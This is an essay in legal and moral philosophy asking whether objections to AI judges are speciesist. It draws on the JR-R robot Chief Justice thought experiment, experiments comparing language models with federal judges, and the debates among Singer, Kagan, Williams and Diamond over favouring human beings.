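# Are objections to machine judges speciesist, or can judgment rightly be reserved to people?

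## What does it mean to say that only people should judge?

Adjudication means deciding a dispute or a criminal charge by applying public standards to the case, with authority over the parties. Courts do most of it, and arbitrators, tribunals and disciplinary boards do some. Until recently every adjudicator was human because there were no other candidates. Large language models, AI systems that read and write text, are now candidates too, and lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether a machine could rightly adjudicate, even if it decided cases as well as human adjudicators do. Some would reserve the role for people even then. Their critics suspect them of valuing humanity for its own sake, a mistake they call speciesism.

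Later writers keep returning to an imaginary case from *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, by Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen (2014), two law professors at the University of Ottawa. Kidnappers badly injure the Chief Justice of the United States during a visit to London and leave him at a hospital, where surgeons cut him open and find a machine. Investigators then establish that "John Roberts" did graduate from Harvard Law School in 1979 and that his career unfolded as the public record has it. A robotics company had built him, got him into Harvard on an embellished application, and then left him alone. Its engineers gave the machine, which Kerr and Mathen call JR-R, the ability to learn and no political agenda, and it went on to write and join a number of landmark decisions. In his retelling, *Chief Justice John Roberts Is a Robot*, Kerr (2019) explains that JR-R wasn't lying about itself,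 because its makers had programmed it to believe it was human.

What, if anything, was wrong with those rulings?

A lawyer who found one of the opinions well argued on Monday has the same grounds for thinking so on Tuesday, after the news from London. The wording hasn't changed, and the news doesn't reveal a misread statute or an overlooked precedent. Still, it would be odd not to care, particularly about a case that JR-R's vote had settled five to four.

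Part of the unease comes from the fraud. The Senate confirmed a man who did not exist, relying on a record that began with a doctored application. But a human impostor with a forged degree would raise the same problem, and American courts already handle it through the de facto officer doctrine, under which they often let the acts of someone with a flawed appointment stand. To set the fraud aside, suppose the company had announced what JR-R was and the Senate had confirmed it anyway. Any objection that remains concerns the machine itself.

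Kerr and Mathen doubted that such a robot could mean an oath of office or take the inner point of view of someone who follows rules. They also held that judges must belong to the communities whose disputes they decide. The constitutional scholar Jack Balkin, who commented on their paper at a conference, reports in *John Roberts: Umpire or Robot?* (2014) that they argued that even robots that believe themselves human and fool everyone they meet cannot be judges. Balkin disagreed. In a report on AI and the courts covered by Lincoln Daily News, the real Chief Justice has since predicted, without giving an argument, that "human judges will be around for a while."

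### Advising and deciding

JR-R decided cases. Most legal software only advises the people who decide them, and treating the two as the same causes a good deal of confusion. A program that summarises evidence, estimates the risk that a defendant will flee or drafts an opinion for a judge to edit is an adviser. A machine judge, as the term is used here, is an AI system whose output is a binding decision without a human having to adopt it first.

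In *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Eugene Volokh describes how a court might move by small steps from using software for advice to letting it decide cases. He starts with software that interprets for witnesses who speak no English, then considers programs that write briefs for lawyers and programs that draft opinions for a judge's approval. If judges almost never need to revise the drafts, he asks, why shouldn't the court promote the program? A law firm does this with a good associate when it stops checking each brief and makes one overall evaluation of the person instead. To decide whether the program should be promoted, Volokh proposes that a panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, read opinions by the program and by human judges without knowing which is which. The program passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average human judge's do.

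People who object to AI judges often welcome AI as an aid to human ones. Justice N. V. Anjaria of India's Supreme Court said in September 2026 that courts and arbitrators may use AI as an aid but must not let it determine the outcome of a case, according to IANS's report *AI can assist justice delivery, but cannot be decision-maker* (2026). Officials in Abu Dhabi similarly maintain that the AI platform they plan for the courts will work under human control, according to Erin's report *В ОАЭ запустят первый в мире судебный ИИ* ("The UAE will launch the world's first judicial AI") (2026).

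In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a person or a machine has judged a case. An American court has held that judicial immunity, which shields judges from lawsuits over their official acts, covers a judge who allegedly relied "wholly" on AI in an order (Reason, *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order*, 2026). If the allegation is true, a machine made the decision and a person signed it. The immunity ruling doesn't settle whether the parties had a judge at all.

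### Correct decisions and legitimate ones

A decision is correct if it gives the answer that the standards require. It is legitimate if whoever made it had the right to decide for the people it binds. A decision can have either quality without the other. Suppose a stranger reads the file in a contract dispute and correctly concludes that the builder owes the homeowner $4,000. The stranger's opinion doesn't change what the builder must do. A county judge's ruling does, even if it is wrong, at least until a higher court overturns it.

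Experiments on AI and judging measure correctness, on which the machines do very well. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that other researchers had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. In the case, a passenger is severely injured in a car that her friend is driving. Her pain and suffering come to $750,000, but she can recover only $250,000 of that if Kansas law applies rather than Nebraska law, which allows her the full amount. Half the versions of the case are heard in Wyoming, where a court must apply the law of the place of the accident. The others are heard in South Dakota, where the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both parties lived. The versions also varied where the crash happened and which party deserved more sympathy.

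The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, barely better than guessing between two answers. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose it every time, and only older models scored below the human judges.

This was one narrow question of law, with the facts already found and the briefs already written, so it tested only a small part of what trial judges do. "Correct" also meant whatever the experimenters took the doctrine to require, but Posner and Saran point out that a standard as loose as South Dakota's gives judges discretion, which some of them may have used. An earlier experiment raises the same problem more sharply. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o, an older model, a simulated war crimes appeal in which 31 federal judges had tended to discount precedent and favour a sympathetic defendant. The model followed precedent and ignored the sympathy. Law students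 had done much the same, and most people would agree that the students were not qualified to be judges. As the paper concedes, whether the model was a better or worse judge than the professionals depends more on old puzzles in legal philosophy than on progress in AI.

Even if everyone settled those puzzles and the machine still did better than human judges, that would show that its answers were good. Whether anyone had to obey them would be a separate question, as it is with the stranger on the bus.

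### What a judge does besides reaching a result

Part of a judge's work is to hear the parties before deciding. Each side gets to put its case to someone who must attend to it. English speakers call this having one's day in court. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) describes a common objection to machine judges, according to which the phrase means having another *human being* adjudicate one's claims.

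A judge also gives reasons. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi distinguishes the outcome of a case from its rationale, meaning the reasons that the decision actually rests on and that are supposed to justify it. Suppose a court orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. If the judge replies that judges who have missed lunch tend to be harsh, Tom has heard a possible cause of the ruling but no reason to pay. Afrouzi thinks Tom could fairly laugh and leave. Tom wanted a reason he could examine and dispute, such as "you promised Chris the money". Lawyers attach legal weight to this duty to explain. An article introduced in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) examines whether the duty limits how much of the work a court can hand over to AI before judging changes its legal character.

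The judge's ruling then binds Tom. He owes ten shillings whether or not he finds the reasons convincing, and officials may take the money if he refuses to pay. This power makes legitimacy a more pressing question for a court than for a newspaper columnist with views on the same dispute.

People disagree about how much the hearing and the reasons matter in themselves. Volokh sees features of human judging, such as the oath and the judge's sense of personal responsibility, as means to a fair and sound result at reasonable cost. Kerr took the opposite view, telling Axios for *Can judging be automated?* that "the process is the point of the exercise."

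### Agents, patients and communities

Judges make decisions that bind people, so they can wrong them, and someone has to answer for those wrongs. In philosophy, a moral agent is something that can act rightly or wrongly and answer for what it does, and a moral patient is something that can be wronged. Most adults are both. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent. Someone who carelessly drops a baby wrongs it, but nobody blames the baby for crying at night.

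JR-R raises both issues, and they need separate answers. If it is a moral agent, a litigant whose case it handled carelessly can hold that against *it*, and not only against the company that built it. If it is a moral patient, the surgeons who find wires under its skin should not switch it off for convenience. Someone could believe that JR-R deserves protection from harm, as babies do, and still deny that it should be a judge.

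The moral community, in the narrow sense, consists of those who owe duties to one another and can hold one another to account. Many writers use the phrase more widely to include everyone we owe duties to, including babies. A political community, such as the citizens of France, is different from both. Arguments about who may judge tend to shift among all three.

### Three conditions in one sentence

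In 1931 the American lawyer Jerome Frank, later a judge, published an essay titled "Are Judges Human?". He argued that judges make choices, even if legal theorists deny it. Lucy (2023) observes in *Algorithms and adjudication* that some jurists now ask whether judges *must* be human. Someone who answers "yes" may be asserting any of three conditions, and each gives a different reason to reject JR-R.

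- The species condition requires a judge to be biologically human. "JR-R may not sit, because it is not a member of *Homo sapiens*."
- The capacity condition requires a judge to be able to do certain things, such as understand reasons or feel for the parties. "JR-R may not sit, because it does not understand what it writes."
- The membership condition requires a judge to belong to a certain community, whatever the judge's abilities. "JR-R may not sit, because it is not one of us."

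The difference is easy to miss because the same people have met all three conditions throughout the history of courts. Only human beings could follow a legal argument, and only they belonged to a community that had courts. Even careful writers can cite several considerations at once. Volokh would welcome machine judges, but he reads the current US Constitution as written with human judges in mind. He points to the oath that judges swear and to an understanding of judges as "human officeholders with human virtues". That phrase might refer to what judges are or to what they can do.

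A person can meet one of these conditions and fail another. A man with advanced dementia is fully human but can no longer follow a trial, so he meets the species condition and fails the capacity condition. A brilliant Norwegian judge has no seat on the Supreme Court of Ohio, for reasons unrelated to her biology or talent. If the relevant community is the people of Ohio, she fails the membership condition.

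On the other hand, a being that is not human might have the abilities. JR-R wrote opinions that passed for a Chief Justice's, and if it also understood what they meant, it would meet a demanding capacity condition. Nothing in the idea of membership rules it out in advance either. *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) suggests that a legal system will be ready for robot judges once it has robot defendants. This requirement concerns a being's place under the law, so a machine could in principle come to meet it.

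Who may judge under the membership condition depends on which community it refers to. If the community is a state, the condition excludes most of humanity. If it is humankind, the condition picks out the same individuals as the species condition, and anyone who wants to distinguish the two conditions has to say what human beings share besides their biology.

### The question that remains

Many objections to machine judges are about performance. The software may invent precedents, absorb prejudices from its training data, or be hacked. These objections are serious for a court considering buying a system, but none of them would apply to a good enough machine, so someone with no other objections should be content to see JR-R confirmed.

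In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) claim there is a "deontic" reason to keep certain areas of judgment human, meaning a reason based on duty or right rather than on better results. They think it would hold even if machines became demonstrably superior in every utilitarian sense. Volokh's first principle, that we should evaluate the result and not the process, comes close to denying this outright.

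The question is whether reserving judgment to people can still be justified once machines decide as well as people do. Here, "as well" means that competent lawyers who didn't know the author would rate a machine's rulings and written opinions as highly as a human judge's. If it covered everything that anyone has ever valued in a judge, the premise would already include the answer. So it leaves open whether the machine understands its own opinions, whether it can answer for them, and whether it belongs among the people it judges. Suppose the Senate knows exactly what JR-R is and accepts that its opinions are as good as any human candidate's. A senator who still votes no, saying that JR-R is not a person, may be relying on any of these three conditions, and the charge of speciesism looks very different depending on which one it is.

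## What is speciesism, and can favouring human beings be defended?

The word "speciesism" comes from arguments about animals. The British psychologist Richard Ryder, who coined it, wrote in *Victims of Science* that he used it "to draw a parallel with racism" (quoted in François Jaquet, *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, 2025). The philosopher Peter Singer then made the word famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). His main examples were that people kill cows, pigs and chickens by the billion for meat and run painful experiments on rats and dogs, though they would refuse to do either to a handful of human beings. Singer thought they discounted the animals' interests merely because the animals weren't human.

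Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, illustrates Singer's objection with an example. Hugh, a human, enjoys Chopin, and Pete, a pig, enjoys wallowing in mud. The mud does exactly as much for Pete's well-being as the music does for Hugh's. Under Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests, these two interests should get the same weight, and someone who gives Hugh's more weight because Hugh is human violates the principle. The principle doesn't require treating pigs and people alike, since Pete would gain nothing from a piano. Singer also thinks it is usually more serious to kill a being that is aware of itself than one that isn't.

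Singer reaches the principle by asking what human equality means. People differ in intelligence, strength and moral capacity, so it would be reckless to base the case against racism on the hope that none of these differences ever correlates with race. In a passage that Bonnie Steinbock quotes in *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, he calls equality "a moral ideal, not a simple assertion of fact". It is a rule that we should give equal weight to people's similar interests. Racists break it when they give less weight to the interests of people of another race. Singer sees no reason why a difference of species should justify an exception to the rule if differences in intelligence don't.

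Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, began to doubt this argument while teaching it, according to *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a Practical Ethics blog post about one of his lectures. Jaquet presents Kagan's objection as a dilemma over what makes two interests "like". If they are alike when they matter equally to the well-being of those who have them, then the principle would, for example, give the same weight to the equal suffering of two prisoners, one innocent and the other serving a just sentence for a horrible crime. Many people would give the innocent prisoner's suffering more weight. If interests are alike only when they match in every morally relevant way, then nobody will deny the principle, but it no longer settles whether species is morally relevant, which was the point in dispute.

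Singer replied, in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, that Kagan had misconstrued both the argument and the principle. Singer meant "like" in the first sense, and pointed out that punishing the guilty deters crime and so serves everyone's interests. As Jaquet notes, this explains why we should punish people, but not why deserved suffering should matter less than undeserved suffering, which is what Kagan asked about. Singer can't appeal to human equality either, because a rule that counts all *human* interests equally would explain it just as well.

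So anyone who favours human beings rejects Singer's principle, and can do so without contradiction, but may still be wrong. Jaquet thinks they are wrong, for a different reason. He argues that being human is a merely biological property, like having brown eyes, and that such properties don't affect how much someone's interests count. The debate then depends on whether being human is a merely biological property.

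### Is speciesism wrong by definition?

Some writers define speciesism as wrong. Oscar Horta, a Spanish philosopher, defines it as the "unjustified disadvantageous consideration or treatment" of those not classified as belonging to a particular species or group of species. The word then works like "murder", which we don't use for a killing we think was justified. James Rachels, an American philosopher, defined speciesism neutrally, as the idea that the interests of one species' members count for more than the interests of others. Someone who accepts that definition can call themselves a speciesist without admitting to doing anything wrong, and a few philosophers do.

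Either definition works, but it's easy to confuse them. A critic may show that you favour human beings, which makes you a speciesist in Rachels's sense, and then condemn you as a speciesist in Horta's sense without arguing that the preference is unjustified. Here "speciesism" means worse consideration or treatment *without justification*, because of species, which is close to Horta's definition. A critic therefore has to prove that a given preference for human beings is speciesist.

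Writers also disagree about whether speciesists must have species in mind as their reason. Jaquet (2024), in *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, describes a racist who ranks white people's interests above Black people's and justifies this by claiming that white people are smarter. This person is plainly a racist, despite never citing race as a reason. But someone can also favour one race without being a racist. Jaquet imagines a planet where the hairy aliens are all happy and the bald aliens are all wretched. Rick, a bald alien, favours the bald because he believes that the interests of the sad deserve extra weight. He would do the same for anyone who was sad, so he isn't favouring the bald because they are bald.

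Jaquet's solution is to look at what causes the treatment, not how people justify it. A missed lunch might explain the ruling against Tom without justifying it, and Jaquet cites a study suggesting that hunger affects real judges. Eight Israeli judges granted about 65% of parole requests right after a food break and fewer and fewer as the next break approached, though other researchers have questioned whether hunger is the explanation. Likewise, species can be the real cause of how people treat pigs, even if those people cite intelligence when asked to explain it.

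### Direct and indirect defences

One can defend favouring human beings directly or indirectly. A direct defence is that species itself matters, so Hugh's interests count for more simply because he is human. An indirect defence is based on something that goes along with being human, such as reason, language or a moral sense.

Direct defences have been unpopular, and Singer once wrote that they had virtually no advocates. Jaquet argues against them not only with his point about biology but also with an image from Richard Dawkins. A man holds his father's hand, the father holds the grandfather's, and so on back to the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, from whom another line leads forward to a living chimpanzee. Nobody could sensibly point to one link and declare the son human and his father not. Any dividing line would be arbitrary, and how much a being's interests count can't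 depend on an arbitrary line, so it can't depend on species.

The lack of a sharp boundary between humans and other species isn't a strong argument against favouring human beings. There is no precise moment at which a child becomes an adult either, and it matters a good deal whether someone is an adult. The creatures near the species boundary are also all extinct.

Indirect defences look more promising, because reason and a moral sense seem like the kind of thing that could matter. They run into the argument from species overlap, though, which goes like this:

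1. An indirect defence must name some ability, other than being human, that gives human interests their extra weight.
2. To justify favouring every human being over every other animal, all human beings must have the ability and no other animal may have it.
3. Whichever important ability the defender names, some human beings lack it or some other animals have it.
4. So no ability justifies favouring every human being over every other animal.

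Philosophers called this the argument from marginal cases until the philosopher Harlan Miller proposed the new name in 2002. The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which has good evidence behind it. Babies aren't rational, psychopaths lack a moral sense, pigs are self-aware, and crows and beavers use tools. If the defender sets the standard low enough to include every baby, pigs will meet it too.

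The conclusion doesn't settle whether we should treat pigs better or babies worse. Almost everyone who uses the argument wants to treat pigs better, although Singer has also defended infanticide in some cases. Someone who defends favouring human beings could settle for favouring only *most* of them, but few people would accept that. Most people want to protect the baby because it's a human baby, and they don't feel they are making an exception to a rule about reasoning.

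Jaquet accepts the overlap argument but thinks it has two limits. It has to be made separately for each proposed ability, and it doesn't work against appeals to properties that nobody can observe. The philosopher Carl Cohen, for instance, maintained that all humans and only humans possess a "rational essence", and it's hard to know what a counterexample to that would look like.

So Jaquet proposes an argument against all indirect defences, which he calls the argument from discordance. It depends on the principle that a feature can only justify treating beings differently on the basis of *that* feature. Suppose Rick is right that the interests of the sad count for more. Then he may favour bald aliens because they are sad, but not because they are bald, even if every bald alien is sad. Similarly, if someone favours humans because they are human and defends this by pointing to reason, their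 defence fails. At best, reason would justify favouring rational beings because they are rational, which is different from favouring humans because they are human.

An obvious objection is that people often use one feature as a sign of another. Someone who cares about sentience, the capacity to feel, might eat aubergines but not fish because only fish have a central nervous system, and that seems reasonable. Jaquet answers that this person bases the choice on sentience and uses the nervous system only as evidence of it. To show the difference, he changes Rick's story. Baldness now usually, but not always, goes with sadness, and Rick relies on it because hair is easier to see than misery. Then a parasite infests the hairy aliens and makes them as miserable as the bald ones. When Rick hears about it, he immediately stops favouring the bald aliens.

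This reply works, but it also shows how much the argument fails to rule out. People who treat "human" as a handy sign of reason aren't favouring humans as such, and they can go on treating every human being better than every pig until someone shows them the exceptions. We need the overlap argument again to show them those exceptions. Jaquet does provide a good way to find out what someone's reason really is, which is to ask what they would do if the ability they mention turned up in a being that wasn't human. If they'd treat that being exactly as before, the ability was never the reason. This test works as well on a senator voting on JR-R as it does on Rick.

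### What someone could have been

Kagan thinks most people would pass this test. According to Practical Ethics, he points out that nobody believes Superman matters less because he belongs to another species. We care whether someone is a person, by which Kagan means a being that is self-conscious and at least minimally rational.

That still leaves the human beings who aren't persons and never will be, such as adults with the most severe cognitive impairments. As Jeff McMahan explains in *On 'Modal Personism'*, Kagan proposes that these human beings belong to a kind whose typical members are persons, so they could have been persons if their early development had gone differently. Kagan calls them modal persons, where "modal" refers to what is possible or necessary. On this view, if a dog and a severely impaired man have the same mental abilities, the man's interests count for more because he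 could have been a person and the dog could not. The overlap argument doesn't apply to this view, since it concerns only the abilities that someone actually has.

The proposal fits what many people feel about such a man, but it isn't quite a defence of favouring human beings. Kagan considers a human being whose genes rule out personhood, and supposes that the same individual couldn't have had different genes. This human couldn't have been a person, and Kagan's intuition is that they would have no higher status than an animal with comparable abilities.

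David DeGrazia (2016), in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, questions whether it should matter what someone could have been. He gives the example of a football team that loses because its kicker misses a field goal on the final play. Supporters may be more upset if the ball bounces off an upright than if it sails wide, because the kicker nearly made it, but the team gets no points either way. Similarly, we might regret that an infant will never become a person, and regret it more if the cause was an unlikely accident, but it's hard to see how that regret raises the infant's moral status.

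DeGrazia also describes two infants born without cerebral hemispheres, one because something went wrong in the womb and the other because of a genetic condition. Neither will ever be conscious, yet on Kagan's view only the first could have been a person, so the first has a higher moral status. I doubt that any parent or nurse would agree.

McMahan objects that Kagan's official definition covers only those who have lost their chance of becoming persons, which leaves out healthy newborns, who still have theirs. He finds it "impossible to believe" that an infant without most of its brain has a higher status than a healthy one. Kagan could broaden the definition to include potential persons, but then a foetus close to birth may outrank a severely impaired adult, and dogs may also qualify. McMahan imagines a gene sequence that makes a dog's brain grow a little each month until, after several years,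 the dog is a person. If scientists developed this, any ordinary dog could become a person, and humans would no longer have a special status.

Kagan doesn't regard the view as finished. He hopes to "go beyond the mere appeal to brute intuition", but *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*, which quotes him, argues that the prospects are poor. So far, he has described an intuition about impaired human beings better than he has justified it.

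### The human prejudice

In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the British philosopher Bernard Williams defended the unpopular direct view, arguing that "it's a human being" can be a good reason to favour someone without any appeal to rationality, language or souls.

Williams thinks the critics misunderstand what people claim when they favour human beings. The critics take the claim to be that humans are more important on some cosmic scale. People did once believe something like that. Renaissance writers celebrated the excellence of man, and even Luther, who thought man was hopelessly fallen, assumed that the fall was of the greatest concern to God. Williams suspects that Bertrand Russell made the same mistake in reverse when he lamented how tiny we are in a vast and pitiless universe, because calling us insignificant on a cosmic scale also assumes that such a scale exists.

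Williams denies that there is any such scale. He argues that things matter from some point of view, and that ours is the only one available for judging human activities. When we put human beings first, we need only mean that they are more important *to us*. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send everyone we can for that reason alone, without first asking whether the people inside are rational.

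Critics respond that appealing to what matters "to us" is no better than a racist's appeal to "one of us", and that a preference we can't give a reason for is a prejudice. Williams replies that the critics can't give the kind of reason they demand either. Singer says that self-awareness, rationality and similar capacities make killing a person especially serious, but why do those capacities matter? It isn't enough to say that we value them, because we value human beings too. The alternative is to say that the world is simply *better* for containing rational beings, which brings back the cosmic ranking.

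As a utilitarian, Singer can also answer that well-being and suffering are what ultimately matter. Williams replies by considering the ideal observer utilitarians sometimes appeal to, who knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about it equally. He asks what it would be like to take on all that suffering, even for a few seconds. He thinks it would be "an unendurable nightmare", and that anyone who really let it guide their actions would want to annihilate the planet.

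Singer objected that he had "never been a negative utilitarian", someone who cares only about reducing suffering, and that an observer who also took in the world's happiness would have no such wish. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Christopher Grau, 2016) quotes this reply but defends Williams, arguing that no decent person could bear that much suffering and stay sane, however much joy came with it. That may well be true of a person, but the ideal observer is a device for catching bias, and it can be useful even if no real person could endure what it is imagined to feel. An auditor can check whether a company has cheated its investors without feeling each investor's loss.

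### The benevolent aliens

Williams ends with a story in which reasonable, benevolent and moderately good-looking aliens arrive. They have run peaceful societies much more successfully than we have, and they've learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to trouble. So they propose to painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

Human beings would probably split over this into what Williams calls collaborators and resisters. He expects the utilitarians to join the collaborators. The resisters would have a slogan like "Defend humanity", and he compares them to Basques who want to keep their own culture when a larger group threatens to absorb it. We can understand what Basque separatists care about even if we disagree with them. Loyalty to one's species would be just as intelligible, and Williams thinks we already have it. We never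 need to mention it because no other creature on earth can appeal to its own species in an argument with us.

Williams then supposes that the aliens, who are fair-minded and know our history well, conclude that things in this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us altogether. People who reject every special attachment to humanity might have to agree. If they hesitated, they couldn't be sure that their hesitation wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. Williams writes that the only question left then seems to be "Which side are you on?"

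It's a powerful question, but it proves less than it seems to. Williams claims only that loyalty to the species is a coherent ethical idea, and he allows that people can argue about its merits. The story also mixes that loyalty with other reasons to resist. I wouldn't want a *human* government to enter my head and painlessly remove my peculiarities, or to kill everyone for the sake of a better world, and my objection would have nothing to do with its species. The resisters could appeal to consent, or to a right not to be killed, and expect a reasonable alien to understand.

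To isolate loyalty to the species, we need a case in which the aliens threaten nobody and we still prefer human beings. Suppose a human and an equally likeable alien are drowning, and I can save only one. Many people would save the human, but some of them would accept that the alien's family had a right to ask why.

### Fellow human beings

Williams says little about what this loyalty consists of in everyday life, but the American philosopher Cora Diamond says more in her essay "Eating Meat and Eating People" (1978). She points out that we don't eat our dead, even if someone has died in an accident and the meat would be perfectly good. A corpse no longer has interests or abilities, so neither can explain why we bury it instead of cooking it.

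Diamond argues that we don't eat people because a human being isn't something to eat, and that we learn this as part of learning what a human being is. We give babies names, sit down to eat with people and hold funerals for them. Through these practices we come to see others as fellow human beings, without first checking whether they qualify. In a later essay, "The Importance of Being Human" (1991), she applies this to people with severe intellectual disabilities. They may lack most of the abilities that philosophers list, but they have a human life to live, as we do, and we can recognise this without comparing their abilities with a chimpanzee's.

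None of this makes her an enemy of animals. As Grau stresses, she thinks we badly underestimate what we owe them.

Grau uses her example against Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist who has written the most detailed attack on Williams. Savulescu argued that we disconnect the feeding tubes of patients in a permanent vegetative state, which shows that we value persons and not human beings. Grau doubts that this practice shows we don't value those patients' lives. And if practices are evidence, our refusal to eat the dead is evidence that we do value human beings. Another example comes from Elizabeth Anderson, who observes that a child has a right to learn a language, whereas even a chimpanzee clever enough to learn one doesn't.

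McMahan admits that it is hard to justify our funeral practices by looking only at what individuals are like, but he reasonably asks whether the theory or the practices should give way. Diamond has shown that the concept "human being" shapes our moral thinking in ways that no list of abilities can, but not that all of these ways are good. Respecting a human corpse doesn't harm other animals, so the practice gives no guidance for cases where the interests of humans and animals conflict. And some societies have had separate cemeteries for Black and white people, where children also learned from burial practices who counted as a fellow and who didn't.

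### Could a racist say the same?

This is the main point in both Savulescu's and Singer's replies to Williams. Williams had argued that when racists had to justify themselves, they rarely stopped at "he's black". They made up claims about intelligence or character that served to protect their position. By contrast, "it's a human being" seems to be a reason on its own. Savulescu answers that this difference is an accident of history, since racists could drop the bad science and simply say that they prefer their own.

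Grau protests that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked, not how they must work, and that Williams admitted the human case could still be a prejudice despite the difference. Both points are correct, but neither answers Savulescu's objection, because a racist who gives no excuses is no better than one who gives false ones. The preference for humans feels natural, but that doesn't justify it either. Singer remarks in *Outsiders* (2004) that it is easy to find thinkers from different times and places who found it intuitively obvious that they had special obligations to people of their own race. He thinks we should answer Williams's final question by saying "I'm on the side that does what is right" instead of listening to our tribal instincts.

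So if loyalty to humanity differs from loyalty to race, it must be for some other reason. Savulescu repeatedly calls species an arbitrary category, defined by chromosomes and by who can breed with whom. Grau answers that Williams meant the ordinary idea of a human being, which people had long before anyone knew about genes, and not the biologist's category.

A thought experiment of Savulescu's helps show the difference. Suppose we discovered that half the people around us were made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered. Savulescu concludes that species never mattered to us, while Grau concludes that we would still count our silicon neighbours as human beings, because the ordinary idea of a human being doesn't depend on chemistry. In a case from the philosopher Travis Timmerman, two human parents have a baby, Anomaly, whose DNA has mutated so much that on a genetic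 definition she belongs to a new species. She looks like any other baby, but her mind will never develop beyond a dog's. Jaquet thinks most people would likewise insist that she is human and reject the definition.

I think Grau is right about the ordinary idea of a human being. But if that idea includes the silicon neighbours, then the loyalty that Williams defends isn't loyalty to *Homo sapiens*. It depends on shared life and upbringing, or perhaps resemblance, and a being that isn't biologically human could have all of those. Race was also an everyday idea before anyone studied genes, so that alone doesn't separate loyalty to human beings from loyalty to a race.

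Williams's better argument depends on who can take part in working out the rules for how we treat one another. A white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat "them", meaning Black people or women, is already prejudiced, because they belong in that conversation and can ask how *they* should treat *him*. Pigs can't take part, so the only question is how we should treat them, and human beings will always have to act as their trustees. This is a real difference between racism and putting people before pigs, and it doesn't rely on any cosmic ranking.

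But this difference is in pigs' abilities rather than their species. Williams sees this, and writes that if creatures arrived who lived by rules they understood and could argue with us, anyone who thought the only question was still how we should treat them would have "seriously underestimated the problem". So the argument protects the preference for human beings only as long as nobody else can dispute that preference. Whether a machine could do so is a question about the moral community, which needs its own discussion.

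Another defence compares this loyalty to love for one's family. A father owes his daughter more than he owes other children because she is *his*, but he doesn't have to think that she matters more than they do. In the same way, human beings might owe each other something extra without ranking higher than anyone else, and a fair-minded alien could accept this, since aliens would owe each other something extra too. Jaquet calls this view indexical speciesism. Part of its appeal is that Singer's principle can't easily rule it out without also ruling out parents' special duties to their children.

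Racists can also compare their race to a family, and some do. The comparison fails because sharing a skin colour isn't a relationship. A father has raised his daughter, and she depends on him, while two strangers of the same race may have no ties at all. A shared history of persecution can create real ties, but they come from the history rather than the skin colour. Humanity resembles a race in that most of its members are strangers to each other. I have a closer relationship with my neighbour's dog than with almost anyone in Peru. Still, people trade with each other, make laws and treaties together, learn each other's languages and can hold each other to promises. Those ties are real, if thin, and they join people of every race. A non-human could in principle form them too.

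So loyalty to humanity differs from loyalty to race, provided that it rests on what people share with each other and not on their biology. But it justifies less than many people would like, because, like loyalty to family, it has limits. A mother may spend her savings on her daughter's piano lessons while other children go without, but she may not take another child's money to pay for them. Likewise, loyalty to humanity might justify saving a person from a burning building before a dog, but it doesn't justify factory farming, and its defenders mostly don't claim that it does. Williams admits that the opponents of speciesism "quite often have a point" about particular policies, and Grau finds the arguments against factory farming utterly convincing. The limits are stricter for someone in a position of trust. If the mother is also judging her daughter's piano competition, she may hope that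 her daughter wins, but she has to score the other children fairly.

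## Is refusing machine judges speciesist?

A senate choosing a judge also holds a position of trust, because the judge will decide the cases of people who had no say in the choice. So someone can accept people's loyalty to humanity and still object when it determines who becomes a judge.

The charge of speciesism is strongest when the candidates are otherwise equal. Suppose a human and a machine want the same seat on a court. They know the same law, reach the same verdicts, write equally good opinions and show frightened witnesses the same patience. A senator votes for the human because she is human. If he had voted for her because she was left-handed, we would ask what left-handedness has to do with judging. If he couldn't tell us, we would conclude that he had decided an important matter on an irrelevant fact. Critics ask the same question about being human when the machine has every quality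 that usually comes with it.

In a 1989 review of a book by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, Robert Brussack asked whether, if a black box were certain to reach the same decisions as a human judge, we would have any reason to prefer one to the other. Volokh, who quotes the question, sees no reason to prefer an inscrutable box made of carbon to an equally inscrutable one made of silicon. He adds that if a program's translations of poems move us, it shouldn't matter that the program has no emotions.

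Human judges often issue orders without giving reasons, and the reasons they do give may not be the real ones, so their ability to explain themselves may not make them less inscrutable than machines. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq, examines the case for such a right. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), Huq doubts that there is a "transparency gap" between people and machines.

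Still, two things can perform identically and differ in a way that matters. A perfect forgery of a $100 bill would buy the same groceries as a real one, but the Treasury would have good reason to reject it because of who printed it. A judge's authority might also depend on something that doesn't show up in written opinions. A blind test can therefore establish that two judges write equally well, but not that being human is the only remaining difference between them. The charge of speciesism works only against someone who can point to no other difference.

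### Names for the charge

Critics of refusing machine judges think that human judges are worth having for their understanding, fairness and mercy. On this view, someone who finds all of these in a machine and still insists on a human being is making a mistake that has been called "humanity-fetishism". It is like the mistake of a miser who starves beside a chest of gold, although gold was worth having for what it could buy.

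Similar terms come from other debates. In the 1970s the astronomer Carl Sagan complained of "carbon chauvinism", the assumption that life on other planets must be built on carbon because ours is. That would be a mistake about what can exist rather than about who may hold office. Still, Volokh's two boxes make it easy to see how the phrase could spread. The philosopher Mary Midgley wrote of "human chauvinism" in discussing how we treat animals and the rest of nature.

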